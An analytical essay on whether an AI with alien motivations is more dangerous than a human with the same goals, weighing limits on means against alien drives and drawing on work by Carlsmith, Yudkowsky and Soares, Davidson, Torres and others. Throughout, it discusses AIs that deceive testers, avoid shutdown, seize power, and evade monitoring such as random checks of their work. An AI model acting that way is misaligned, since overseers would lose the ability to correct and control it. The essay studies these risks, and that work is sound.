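# Is an AI with alien motivations more dangerous than a human with the same goals?

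## The claim, the opposing view and the terms needed

People who study AI risk disagree about how much an AI's motives matter. An AI system has alien motivations if they differ so much from human ones, in content or structure, that people predict them badly. Some argue that such a system is no more dangerous than a human with the same goals, because both can do harm only as far as they can act. They conclude that the sensible precaution is to limit what the system can do, starting with its control of robot arms and other machinery. Others argue that strange values that are harmless in a weak system become dangerous as the system gains the power to pursue them. Engineers face this question whenever they decide what a system may connect to.

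Suppose a man and an AI each want, above all else, an exact count of the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. (Here, an AI "wants" something if its choices tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.) Neither is dangerous, because the man has only a bucket, a magnifying glass and two weeks' holiday, and the AI runs on a laptop with no network connection and has only a folder of beach photographs.

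Wind, waves and swimmers keep moving the sand, so an exact count needs a beach where nothing moves. If the man had an army, he would clear the island and wall off the sea. If the AI had the same army, with officers who carried out the AI's written orders, it would do the same for the same reason. The residents would lose their homes in both cases.

A defender of the first position will point out that replacing the man with the machine did not change the danger, but adding the army did. An opponent will point out that the goal was already present on the laptop, and nobody thought it needed further attention.

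### The two arguments

The claim, in steps:

1. An agent harms people only by acting, where giving an answer or an order counts as acting.
2. Acting takes means: the skill to do a thing, and a tool or an opening to do it with.
3. Two agents with the same goals and the same means are equally dangerous, whatever material they consist of.
4. So an AI with alien motivations is no more dangerous than a human with those motivations and those means.
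5. So the sensible precaution is to restrict the AI's means, beginning with physical manipulators, the devices through which software moves matter directly.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the parity argument. It depends mostly on step 3, where "the same goals" has to cover a lot, including whatever else each agent cares about and how persistently each pursues its goals. The argument also only compares the AI's danger with the human's. An obsessed human with an army is very dangerous, so learning that an AI is no worse may not be very reassuring.

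Step 5 follows from step 4 only if we add the premise that people can control an AI's means more reliably than its goals. That premise has some support. A technician can unplug a robot arm and see that it has stopped, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers still cannot set an AI agent's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour. The paper also gives some support to the emphasis on means, since it says that superhuman capabilities would be a serious danger even in an agent with only ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws.

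The opposing view, in the same form:

1. An AI's goals can lie much further from normal human goals than any person's do.
2. In a weak system such goals have few visible effects, so people get little evidence about them and little reason to correct them.
3. As a system's agency grows (its intelligence, its tools and its persistence taken together), it pursues its goals into situations where they collide with what people need.
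4. Agency tends to grow, because developers add to it and because a capable system can acquire means for itself.
5. So values that were harmless in a weak system become hazardous, and restricting its means at the start does not remove the hazard.

On step 3, Bengio and colleagues argue that a small ambiguity in the safety instructions people give a system can have large consequences once the system has a lot of computing power for planning. Writers on AI risk add that many different goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

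The first half of step 4 is hard to dispute, as the leading AI companies are openly building agents meant to plan and act on their own across most of the tasks that people do. The second half is more speculative. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a civilisation of a billion copies of John von Neumann, a famously quick mathematician, who think at 10,000 times human speed and start with only an internet connection. He argued that they would find human helpers hopelessly slow and would want to build a physical presence of their own. That may be right, but the example assumes enormous capability. At some level between the laptop with the beach photographs and a billion von Neumanns, a system becomes able to acquire means that nobody gave it, and the example doesn't show where that level is.

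An opponent can accept the whole parity argument and still reject step 5 of the claim, because the argument compares two agents at one moment, with their means held fixed. The opposing view is about what happens afterwards. The main disagreement is over whether an AI's means stay within the limits people set. A smaller one is over how much we can learn from comparing an AI with a human who has the same goals, when hardly any such humans exist.

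### Where the opposing view came from

Yudkowsky warned in his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" against predicting AI by analogy with people, because human minds make up a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that HotAir's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* reproduces, that an AI can be less humanlike in its motivations than a creature from another planet. The creature evolved, so it probably shares some concerns with other evolved creatures, such as food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring. If it belongs to a social species, it may also be loyal to its group, resent free riders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this for its own sake. Its only final goal, the thing it pursues for no further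 reason, could be to count the sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi or maximise the number of paper clips.

Bostrom also argued that goals like these would be easier to build than humanlike ones. A programmer can easily write code that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but code that reliably measures human flourishing is much harder to write. This is a good argument about goals written by hand. It applies less directly to language models, because developers first train them to continue human text. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the possibility that models pick up human goals and ways of thinking from that text. The passage is therefore a strong argument that alien goals are possible, but a weaker argument that any particular system has them.

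Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general principle that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a position along one axis doesn't determine the position along another at right angles to it. The thesis is about what is possible, so it would still be true if every AI anyone ever built turned out kind. But if it is right, nobody can infer that a system has decent goals from its intelligence alone.

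Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told an interviewer that computers with any intelligence at all would be very friendly, because humans are such accomplished killers that getting in their way would be stupid. On this argument, the machine behaves well because people could destroy it, so we can't infer its goals from its good behavior. If people lost the power to destroy it, it would lose that reason to behave well, and more intelligence would not give it another.

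### Where the claim came from

Bentley was answering Alexander Kruel, who emailed questions to researchers and other thinkers and published the replies on LessWrong, a community blog with a long interest in AI risk. *interview series on risks from ai* lists 36 names, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013 and reprints Kruel's standard email, which describes the interviews as informal. They record what some well-informed people thought before the current generation of AI, and treating them as a poll would be a mistake.

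Pat Hayes, a computer scientist, gave the reply closest to the spirit of the claim. When Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build general intelligence, Hayes said no. He thought a superintelligent question-answering system would be like an unworldly scholar who wants to be left alone to think and who answers whatever questions people bring. Such a system, he thought, would have "no ambition and in any case no means to achieve any far-reaching changes". He saw no inherent danger in it, and he put the chance of human extinction from badly built AI at zero. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that nanotechnology could transform the physical environment but AI could not.

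Hayes gives two reasons here. The first, that the machine has no ambition, rested partly on his belief that nobody was trying to build a machine with any. That is no longer true, because companies are deliberately building agents that pursue goals. The claim relies on the second reason, that the machine has no means. This holds for a machine that only answers questions, provided that nobody acts on the answers. That is a strange assumption, since people built the machine to ask it questions.

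Richard Carrier, a historian, came closer to the claim's practical conclusion. He told Kruel that for now people need only limit the power of an artificial general intelligence when it is created, and that the work on making it friendly can follow. He also proposed a test based on human parity, using Apple's voice assistant Siri as his example. The test asks what an army of human hackers could do if they had broken into Siri and could run it from a million terminals. The answer would indicate which safeguards Siri needs. This exercise is useful and requires no theory of Siri's motivations. Carrier had in mind limits on software and computing, such as capping Siri's processing space and preventing it from rewriting its own core code.

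Carrier's estimate of the danger is tiny only because he thought an AI was so unlikely to have the means to cause harm. He considered an AI with so much more power than its makers intended that they could not take the power back. Given such an AI, he put the chance of involuntary human extinction at between 0.33 and 0.67. But he put the chance of getting such an AI at less than 10⁻²⁰, because AI depends on power grids, on servers that people can smash and on an internet that they can shut down by hand, and because any attempt to escape that dependence would be too obvious to succeed. If the second figure were one in a hundred, multiplying the two would give a 0.3 to 0.7 per cent chance of human extinction, which is alarming. Carrier's reasons are decent grounds for thinking such an AI unlikely, but they come nowhere near justifying a figure as low as 10⁻²⁰.

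Other replies contain other parts of the claim. Michael Littman, who works on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), thought it was impossible to prove an AI friendly and remarked that people cannot prove even other people friendly, after thousands of years of practice. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina, when asked about an AI that rapidly improves itself, first thought that this would require robots able to build or modify hardware. He allowed that a system might do it through software alone, though that seemed far off to him.

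### Terms

An AI that orders supplies for a hospital pharmacy can serve as the example for all the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, or motivation | What a system's choices tend to bring about or respect, whether or not it feels anything | The AI's orders keep the shelves full |
| Alien motivations | Motivations whose content or structure differs so much from human ones that people predict them badly | The AI favours drugs whose names have seven letters |
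| Proxy goal | A goal that captures only part of what people care about | Full shelves, when the hospital cares about healthy patients |
| Capability | What a system could do if it had the tools and the opportunity | The AI could talk a supplier into a discount, if it had an email account |
| Affordance | A tool, connection or opportunity that lets a system affect the world in a particular setting | The email account |
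| Permission | The limit on how far a system may use an affordance it has | It may email suppliers but needs a signature to spend over $500 |
| Means of action | Capability and affordances together: what a system can in fact do | With both the skill and the account, it gets the discount |
| Physical manipulator | A device through which software moves matter directly | A robot that takes boxes off the shelves |
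| Agency | The combination of intelligence, affordances and persistent pursuit of goals | The AI plans a month of orders and tries another supplier when one refuses |
| Propensity | How likely a system is to use a capability in a harmful way when it can | How often it lies to suppliers, out of a thousand chances to do so |
| Instrumental convergence | The thesis that many different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate ones | Shutdown would stop the AI from filling shelves and a sand-counter from counting, so both have a reason to avoid it |
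| Parity argument | The argument that two agents with the same goals and the same means of action are equally dangerous | The AI and a pharmacist both want to hoard morphine and hold the same keys |

People easily confuse capability with affordance. If the hospital closes the email account, the AI loses an affordance but keeps the capability, which it can use again when somebody opens a new account next year. Most of Carrier's reassurance is about affordances. Taking an axe to the server, for example, leaves a copy of the same program on another server as capable as before.

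Bengio and colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they describe ways to reduce each of its three components. Developers can limit a system's intelligence by confining its knowledge to one specialised field, its affordances by narrowing the range of actions open to it, and its goal-directedness by making sure that it plans only a short way ahead. Each component comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and almost none of another. The sand-counter on the laptop may have been highly intelligent and goal-directed, but it lacked affordances. Hayes's question-answerer has great intelligence and, if he is right, very little of the other two.

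The claim implies limiting the second component, an AI's affordances, whatever its goals. Its opponents worry that an AI with enough intelligence and goal-directedness will find new affordances. Bengio and colleagues prefer to work on goal-directedness. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world, which sounds much like Hayes's scholar. Hayes took for granted that such a machine would be harmless. Bengio and colleagues expect that theirs could acquire goals during training, and much of their research plan is about preventing this.

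## Set up a fair comparison between the AI and the human

We can run the parity argument's comparison on a real system by listing everything the system's choices tend to bring about or respect, then imagining a person with the same means whose choices do the same. We then look for any remaining differences and ask whether they make the AI more or less dangerous.

Casual comparisons usually change the goals and the means together. A dictator with an army looks worse than a chatbot with no tools, but we can't tell from this whether to worry about his mind or his army. Torres (2016), a philosopher who studies human extinction, separates the two in *Agential Risks*. Torres calls anything that can choose its own actions an agent, whatever it is made of, and any technology an agent could use for its ends a tool. Torres imagines one world with many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants,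 who are all gentle, and another with only one such technology but a warlike population. Somebody who counted only the technologies would wrongly choose the warlike world as the safer one. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, offers a similar choice between a world where almost everyone has access to such technologies and a world where a quarter of the people have access to the only one.

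These examples fit the parity argument in one way, because they don't depend on what the inhabitants are made of. They also suggest that anyone who looks only at an AI's means misses something.

It is hard to give the person the same means as the AI. In the hospital pharmacy, we could give a human pharmacist the AI's email account and its $500 spending limit, so that the two had the same affordances and permissions. But if the AI can write to a thousand suppliers in a few minutes and the pharmacist can't, they don't have the same capability. We could count speed as part of the means and imagine a pharmacist who types that fast, but no such person exists, so we can't judge from experience how dangerous she would be.

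### What "the same goals" can mean

Hardly anyone wants anything as single-mindedly as the man counting sand on Boracay, so it helps to replace him with two men.

Nils, a retired surveyor, badly wants the exact count. He also wants to stay out of prison, gets tired in the heat, loves his sister and hates confrontation. If he had an army, he might order it to clear the island of people. But then his sister would phone, or a fisherman would weep in front of him, or a lawyer would warn him that he could go to prison for it, and he might settle for an estimate.

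Oskar wants the count and nothing else. He eats and avoids prison only so that he can keep counting. When his sister phones, he treats the call as an interruption.

The parity argument fails if it is about Nils, because it works only if he and the AI share all their goals, and they share just one. An AI that wants only the count is more dangerous than Nils because it lacks everything that holds him back.

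If the argument is about Oskar, it holds as far as goals are concerned. He cares only about what the AI cares about, so their goals give us no reason to fear one more than the other. But people who find a comparison with humans reassuring are usually thinking of someone like Nils.

Ordinary human motives can increase the danger as well as reduce it. Torres describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had a long zoning dispute with his town. In June 2004 he armoured a bulldozer, fitted it with gun-ports and drove it through building after building for more than two hours. The police fired 200 rounds at it but failed to stop it. Some residents who sympathised with him said that he took care not to injure anyone, and he was the only person who died. An AI whose only goal was to flatten the town would not have needed a grudge to start, and it would have had no scruples about injuring people.

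A real AI system may not resemble Oskar. Developers train language models to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm, and that training may partly work. So the list of goals has to include the restraints on both the human and the AI. Writing only "wants to keep the shelves full" for both the pharmacist and the AI would describe their jobs but leave out those restraints.

### What still differs when the goals are equal

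Suppose that the AI really does have Oskar's goals and no others, and that Oskar has the same tools and permissions. Several differences remain.

The AI may think much faster than the human. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about AI systems that only answer questions, considers a mind that reasons a thousand times faster than a person. It could do research much more quickly, and it could plan each remark in a conversation without anybody noticing a pause. Torres cites a calculation by Yudkowsky that a brain running a million times faster than normal would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Speed makes the AI more dangerous, but it helps less when the AI has to wait for physical events, such as a change of tide.

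Developers can also copy the AI. There is only one Oskar, and he took decades to become the man he is, whereas an AI needs to learn a skill only once before its operators can run as many copies as their computers allow. The paper on oracles adds that if an AI's motivation faded as a person's does, its operators could save a version from when it was most motivated and reload it whenever the motivation weakened. Human fanatics get bored, fall in love or get injured, which has probably prevented a good deal of harm, but copying removes that protection.

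Copies of an AI may also coordinate more easily than people do. A man with an army has to persuade his officers, pay them and worry that one of them will reveal his plans. The paper imagines AIs with different skills networked into a "super-committee", which would share information faster than any human organisation and, it argues, out-think any human group. This argument assumes that the AIs have compatible motivations. Copies that all want the sand counted, no matter who counts it, would cooperate. If each copy wanted to do the counting itself, they would be rivals, and having more of them might even make people safer.

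Software doesn't catch diseases or go hungry, which matters because the fear of dying protects us from a lot of people. Torres asks who would deliberately kill everyone on Earth if all it took was pressing a button. Anyone who did would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too, which rules out most states and political terrorists. An AI that released a deadly germ wouldn't have to be suicidal, and it needn't want anyone dead either. Torres uses the familiar example of an AI that wants paper clips and treats human bodies as a supply of atoms.

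This advantage lasts only if the AI can manage without people. If everyone who ran the power stations died, the computers would soon stop, so an AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep those people alive. Dependence on human labour therefore makes an AI less dangerous, which is one argument for not giving it robots. Oskar also depends on other people for food, but if the electricity grid failed he might survive by growing his own, whereas no present AI could keep running. Needing people to keep working wouldn't stop the AI from treating them badly, though.

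Threats work differently on Oskar and an AI with the same goal. Oskar dislikes prison only because it would interrupt the count, but that is enough to deter him, because he has one body and the police can lock it up. The AI would have the same reason to avoid shutdown, but threatening one copy achieves little if another copy will finish the count.

A poor chance of success may deter the AI better. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* focuses on AIs for which trying to take over would be rational, and assumes that such an AI must see at least some realistic chance of succeeding. As Bentley argued, an AI like that has reason to behave as long as people can stop it. But if it expects engineers to replace it next month whatever it does, it loses little by trying and failing, and we can't threaten it with much worse. On balance, people have less power to deter the AI than to deter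 Oskar.

The ability to inspect and retrain an AI, by contrast, is a reason to think it less dangerous than the human. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argues that developers can watch an AI's actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than society can watch a person, and can reward it based on what they see. A reader who replied to the LessWrong version added that people could keep an AI's mind unchanged after appointing it to a post, which they can't do with a human official, so that power would not corrupt it.

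All this helps only if the inspectors understand what they see. Another reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward. Developers could then be unable to tell an AI with good goals from one waiting to act on bad ones. This objection is much stronger for very capable systems than for weak ones. Being able to look inside a weak system and retrain it is a real advantage that developers wouldn't have with Oskar.

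The parity argument can account for speed, copying and coordination, because they affect what an agent can do and so count as means. But retraining, punishment and cutting off the electricity are things other people can do to the agent, and step 3 of the argument doesn't include them.

A defender could reply that an agent's means include whatever it can get away with, so these count too. Then the argument is true, but the human in it is unlike any real person. He thinks a thousand times faster than we do, exists in many places at once, never gets sick, needs a power station to stay alive and lets engineers read and rewrite his mind. We have no idea how dangerous such a human would be, so knowing that an AI is no more dangerous than he is doesn't help us judge how dangerous the AI is.

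### Humans who wanted mass destruction

Some real people have resembled Oskar, and their history gives some evidence about what limits the harm such people do. Torres complained in 2016 that scholars had studied dangerous technologies in detail but had said little about who would use them. The button test was an attempt to correct this. It gives everyone the same unlimited means, so whether someone presses the button depends only on their goals.

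Torres sorted the candidates into five groups: superintelligent AI, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres considered superintelligent AI the greatest long-term threat of the five, and found no notable human group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. Apocalyptic groups have generally expected some of their own side to survive. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, believing they were leaving Earth for a spacecraft, but they killed no one else.

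Torres thinks that some individuals would have pressed the button, such as the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 and killed 13 people. Nobody can check that guess, but we do know that they had also made propane bombs, which failed to explode. With the same intentions and working bombs, they could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had a much larger aim. It mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian beliefs, and from Christianity it took the idea of Armageddon, which it expected to be a third world war. It taught that only people with great karma and people under its protection would survive. In 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. In Torres's account, they were trying to set off the events that would lead to that war. Torres puts the toll at 12 dead and up to 5,000 ill.

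The attack was terrible, but it fell far short of a world war. Although the cult had the motive, releasing sarin in a subway could never have caused the destruction its beliefs required. Its means limited the harm, much as we would expect if the claim is true.

The Aum case gives less support to the claim's practical advice. Nobody gave Aum its nerve gas, so a rule against giving it weapons would have changed nothing. The cult's goals may also have helped limit the damage. It expected its own members to survive, so it had a reason to avoid a weapon that would kill everybody. An AI that cannot catch diseases would not have that reason.

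Cultists may also be the wrong humans to compare with a powerful AI. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that its author's neighbours have no influence over whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, because very few groups can affect such events. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) discusses Luke Kemp's related idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts by asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Torres wants researchers to combine this approach with the study of people who would cause a global catastrophe on purpose.

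The two questions may have quite different answers. A president or a company director can have ordinary goals and still do more damage than any cult. Torres thought in 2016 that far more agents might cause a catastrophe by accident than would choose to. A powerful person with ordinary goals is often the better comparison for an AI with a lot of power.

### Whether human motives are safer at equal power

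Davidson compares an AI that takes over the world with a person, or a small group, who uses AI to do it. He leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, although he calls his essay a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its conclusions. He asks how bad a takeover would be if it happened, which is separate from how likely it is.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still rewards some of the same behaviour. Developers reward language models for appearing kind and helpful, and can do so far more consistently than any society can with its members, so he expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human.

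We have to compare the humans and AIs that would take over the world, not randomly chosen ones. Davidson makes this point with a graph, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose we score everyone's values, and humans average 50 while AIs average 60. We know the range of human values fairly well and know much less about future AIs, so the human scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 and the AI scores have one of 30. Suppose also that any human or AI that scores below 30 would seize power if they could.

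If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of the humans and 16 per cent of the AIs fall below the line. Those humans score about 26 on average, and those AIs about 14. So even if AIs have better values than humans on average, the AIs that seize power can have worse values than the humans who do.

Davidson then rejects the single line, arguing that whether somebody seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term aims are. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values. If he is right, the outlook for AIs is less bleak than the invented numbers suggest.

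Among humans, taking over the world may select strongly for bad character. Davidson expects the sort of person who does it to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. He thinks an AI is less likely to be cruel for its own sake. But he allows that many bad people behave badly to get something, and might stop once they had everything. He also expects an AI to make fewer catastrophic mistakes, though a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

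He also gives an argument against his own view. Future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward finishing the work and using resources efficiently but reward kindness much less. An AI that took over with those drives might fill the future with efficient activity of no value to anyone.

Several LessWrong readers thought he had underestimated this problem. One agreed with him about AIs trained mainly on human text, with a little human feedback afterwards, but not about AIs trained heavily on results. Another pointed out that AIs trained by rewards have often learned goals their trainers never intended. For example, one system learned to look for rulers when its trainers wanted it to look for tumours.

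One reader also objected that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, because people mostly want things from other people, whether love or terrified obedience, and need them alive to get those things. The reply was that this has never been tested, since conquerors have always needed cooperation and no human has had enough power to do without it. One reader thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The reader who had raised the objection answered that even this, unlike extinction, would leave survivors who might one day build something better. That seems right to me, but it depends on the survivors getting the chance.

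Readers also listed reasons that Stalin would be safer than an AI that wants paper clips. He had to sleep, he needed other people's approval, he had one body that somebody could attack, and he was going to die. Someone replied that a ruler with powerful AI might escape nearly all of these limits, because the AI could work while he slept, guard him from assassins and perhaps keep him alive indefinitely. If so, making the human as powerful as the AI also removes many of the limits that make human rulers bearable, and the outcome depends much more on what he wants.

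The 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that even Putin's considered values would probably produce a better future than those of a current language model left to develop on its own. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what a person would want if they knew more, had thought for much longer and no longer had to fight to stay in power. The essay argues that autocrats do many of their worst acts to keep their position, that they reach it mainly through competence, and that they have friends and a sense of beauty like anyone else. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that plenty of people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and rated a future under Putin's control as worse than extinction.

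In the comments on a reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one reader guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. The reader thought cruel people were more likely to seek power, and so put the risk of ending up with such a ruler at about 10 per cent. Others argued about whether enjoying cruelty helps people gain power. One compared the pursuit of power to baseball, where players have to run but those who most love running aren't necessarily the best players. The percentages are guesses, and we can't test them well because every ruler we could study has had rivals.

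The disagreement with Davidson depends mainly on what an AI would want. He agrees that human rulers can be dreadful, but he doubts that AIs will care about anything truly alien, because he thinks humans and AIs form much the same concepts of the world. If he is right, an AI with as much power as a dictator might well be safer than the dictator. But if an AI could have truly alien goals, the dictator may be safer, because he probably at least wants people to exist.

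## Judge how alien the motivations are and what that changes

An AI can be alien in the concepts it thinks with, the drives behind its choices, or what it does. Being alien in one of these ways doesn't make it alien in the others.

The AI that orders supplies for the hospital pharmacy could have alien concepts or alien drives. Suppose it learned what a full shelf looks like from camera images, so it counts a shelf of empty boxes as full. It wants full shelves, as a pharmacist does, but its concept of a full shelf is alien. Now suppose instead that it understands shelves and medicines exactly as a pharmacist does, but its strongest drive is an alien one, to stock drugs whose names have seven letters. Aspirin, insulin and heparin all have seven letters, so its orders might look sensible for months, and the staff might blame the supplier when morphine ran short.

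An AI's motivations, however odd, do harm only through its behaviour. They don't harm a patient until they change an order, and a patient who needs morphine is just as badly off if an ordinary pharmacist forgot to order it.

The AI's concepts and drives still matter because they determine what it will do when something changes. If the doctors switch from heparin to enoxaparin, a pharmacist who cares about patients will order enoxaparin. The AI with the seven-letter drive will keep ordering heparin, and nobody who had seen only its past orders could have predicted that.

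In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls motivations human-like if they use human concepts. By that definition, an AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible would have human-like motivations if it meant the same thing by "paper clip" as we do, even though no human has that goal. So finding human concepts inside a model doesn't show that it has human goals.

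Carlsmith also thinks we should judge how alien an AI is by whether the whole system behaves differently from a human in ways that could be catastrophic. He warns against looking for alienness in its internal mechanisms, because a person's choices also come from a tangle of circuits and rules of thumb.

### The argument from alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that alien drives would lead to disaster. Carlsmith's essay is partly a review of the book, and he reconstructs its argument roughly like this:

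1. Anything like current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that contains almost nothing of value to humans.
3. A superintelligent AI with these drives could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will take over and make the world worthless to them.

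The book supports step 1 with an analogy. Natural selection favoured humans who had children, and so gave them a taste for sex and for certain foods. Those tastes served the purpose well enough until people invented condoms and ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs similar tastes that stand in for whatever earned the reward, and new technology to show how far those tastes are from what the developers wanted.

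Step 2 comes from an older idea that human values are fragile. If a very powerful agent pursues slightly wrong values to the extreme, little of what people care about may survive. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might fill the universe with copies of one good experience.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the parity argument, since none of this requires the agent to be a machine.

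Carlsmith isn't sure step 1 is true. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. Language models learn from human writing first, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to train them to have these traits. He thinks having these concepts so early makes them more likely to shape a model's motivations, though a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it.

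He also complains that pessimists count bizarre behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to align, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were pessimistic before the bad cases appeared, and that on their theory good behaviour at this stage isn't much evidence either way.

Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the AIs we build with current methods have strange motivations, and he assumes this in the rest of his reply.

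### Why a strange AI might still be safe

Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that people would trust to run the whole future even though they couldn't correct it. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign would need exactly the right values and that current methods can't supply them, but he doesn't want anyone to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over the world, because power is useful for good aims too. Carlsmith wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

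An AI of that kind can have slightly wrong motivations and still be safe. Carlsmith imagines one whose honesty stops it from lying to gain power. He then replaces honesty with "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The altered AI may still refuse to tell such lies. People often get by with similar differences. A shopkeeper could trust two employees with the till even if they disagreed about whether it is honest to tell children that Father Christmas is real.

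Carlsmith thinks that rejecting rogue options is like sorting photographs of cats, whereas optimising the future is like making the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat rarely matters when sorting photographs, and people find image classifiers reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no human would make. But searching for the most cat-like image is likely to find and exaggerate whatever is wrong with the idea. He offers this comparison as an intuition and says he would like to see more rigorous arguments about it.

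For this to work, the AI has to judge the action it is considering. An AI that wanted to minimize the number of lies might tell one lie now to prevent five later. Carlsmith wants an AI that asks whether this action is a lie and, if so, doesn't do it. Similarly, it should obey an instruction to shut down, even though doing so prevents it from obeying later instructions.

Carlsmith also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much ambition it takes to make an AI dangerous. They argue that in a huge mixture of preferences at least one will be open-ended, so the AI will always have some use for a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to seize power, but perhaps not a sufficient one. The AI will also weigh how content it is already, how much it objects to the methods and how much it fears failing. If it could take over easily in many ways, almost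 any reason would be enough. But if people have closed off most of those ways and would probably catch it trying the others, its scruples and fear of failure may deter it.

People can tolerate more flaws in an AI's motivations when it has fewer ways to go rogue. This is a reason to limit an AI's means that doesn't depend on the parity argument.

Carlsmith's main complaint is that the book leaves a gap in its argument. An AI with alien drives will behave strangely in some situations, but it may never meet those situations, and its strange behaviour may not involve seeking power. For example, an AI that fills the pharmacy with heparin causes serious trouble without trying to take over the hospital.

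Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a sudden change. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no chance of going rogue, and then test it thoroughly at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check.

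### What Carlsmith concedes

Customers will want AIs that achieve long-term results, such as making money over ten years. An AI with a task like that has some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If developers forbid some methods, it may use the nearest method they forgot to forbid. For example, an AI that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying.

Each prohibition also needs the right weight. If a prohibition is too weak, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, but if it is too strong, the AI may become obsessed with it. For example, a pharmacy AI with an absolute ban on ordering the wrong drug might never order anything.

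Carlsmith says these problems would arise even if an AI interpreted its instructions exactly as a human would. Alien motivations make the problems worse because people find it harder to predict how the AI will apply a rule in a new case. They could also lead an AI to deceive its testers, if one of its drives made it favour some distant goal that people would hate. Carlsmith admits that the comparison with cat pictures does not hold here, since nobody worries that an image classifier sorts photographs correctly to fool its makers.

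One reader thought he was too hopeful about giving an AI scruples. The reader argued that people keep to rules largely because of how they see themselves, whereas developers will mostly train AIs to get results. Getting results would then be the AI's main drive, and the rules would be a superficial constraint that it had a reason to get around. That is a guess about future training, but a reasonable one, given how much developers want agents that finish difficult tasks.

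Carlsmith, who wrote in a personal capacity shortly before joining Anthropic, is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, because people can still restrict what they can do and check most of their work. He hopes these AIs will help with the research needed to make stronger ones safe. He says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous". He thinks it might work, but he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the idea of needing to try it.

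His reply is a good answer to the claim that alien drives make catastrophe almost certain, but it gives us much less reason to believe that any particular AI will refuse a chance to go rogue.

### Whether AI values will be alien at all

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs will have very alien values. Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* sets out Hanson's reasons. Hanson expects people to design AIs that think and act roughly as humans do, so that they fit into jobs and other roles that humans already fill. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs, as they restrain us. He suspects that people who fear AIs more than they fear future humans are showing an ordinary prejudice against outsiders.

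Carlsmith thinks this argument moves too quickly from the roles AIs will fill to the values they will have. A hospital can train an AI to be a polite and punctual pharmacist without learning what it would do if it owned the hospital. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the hard power. Fear of someone different can be reasonable rather than prejudiced. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you have good reason to worry when Bob gains power.

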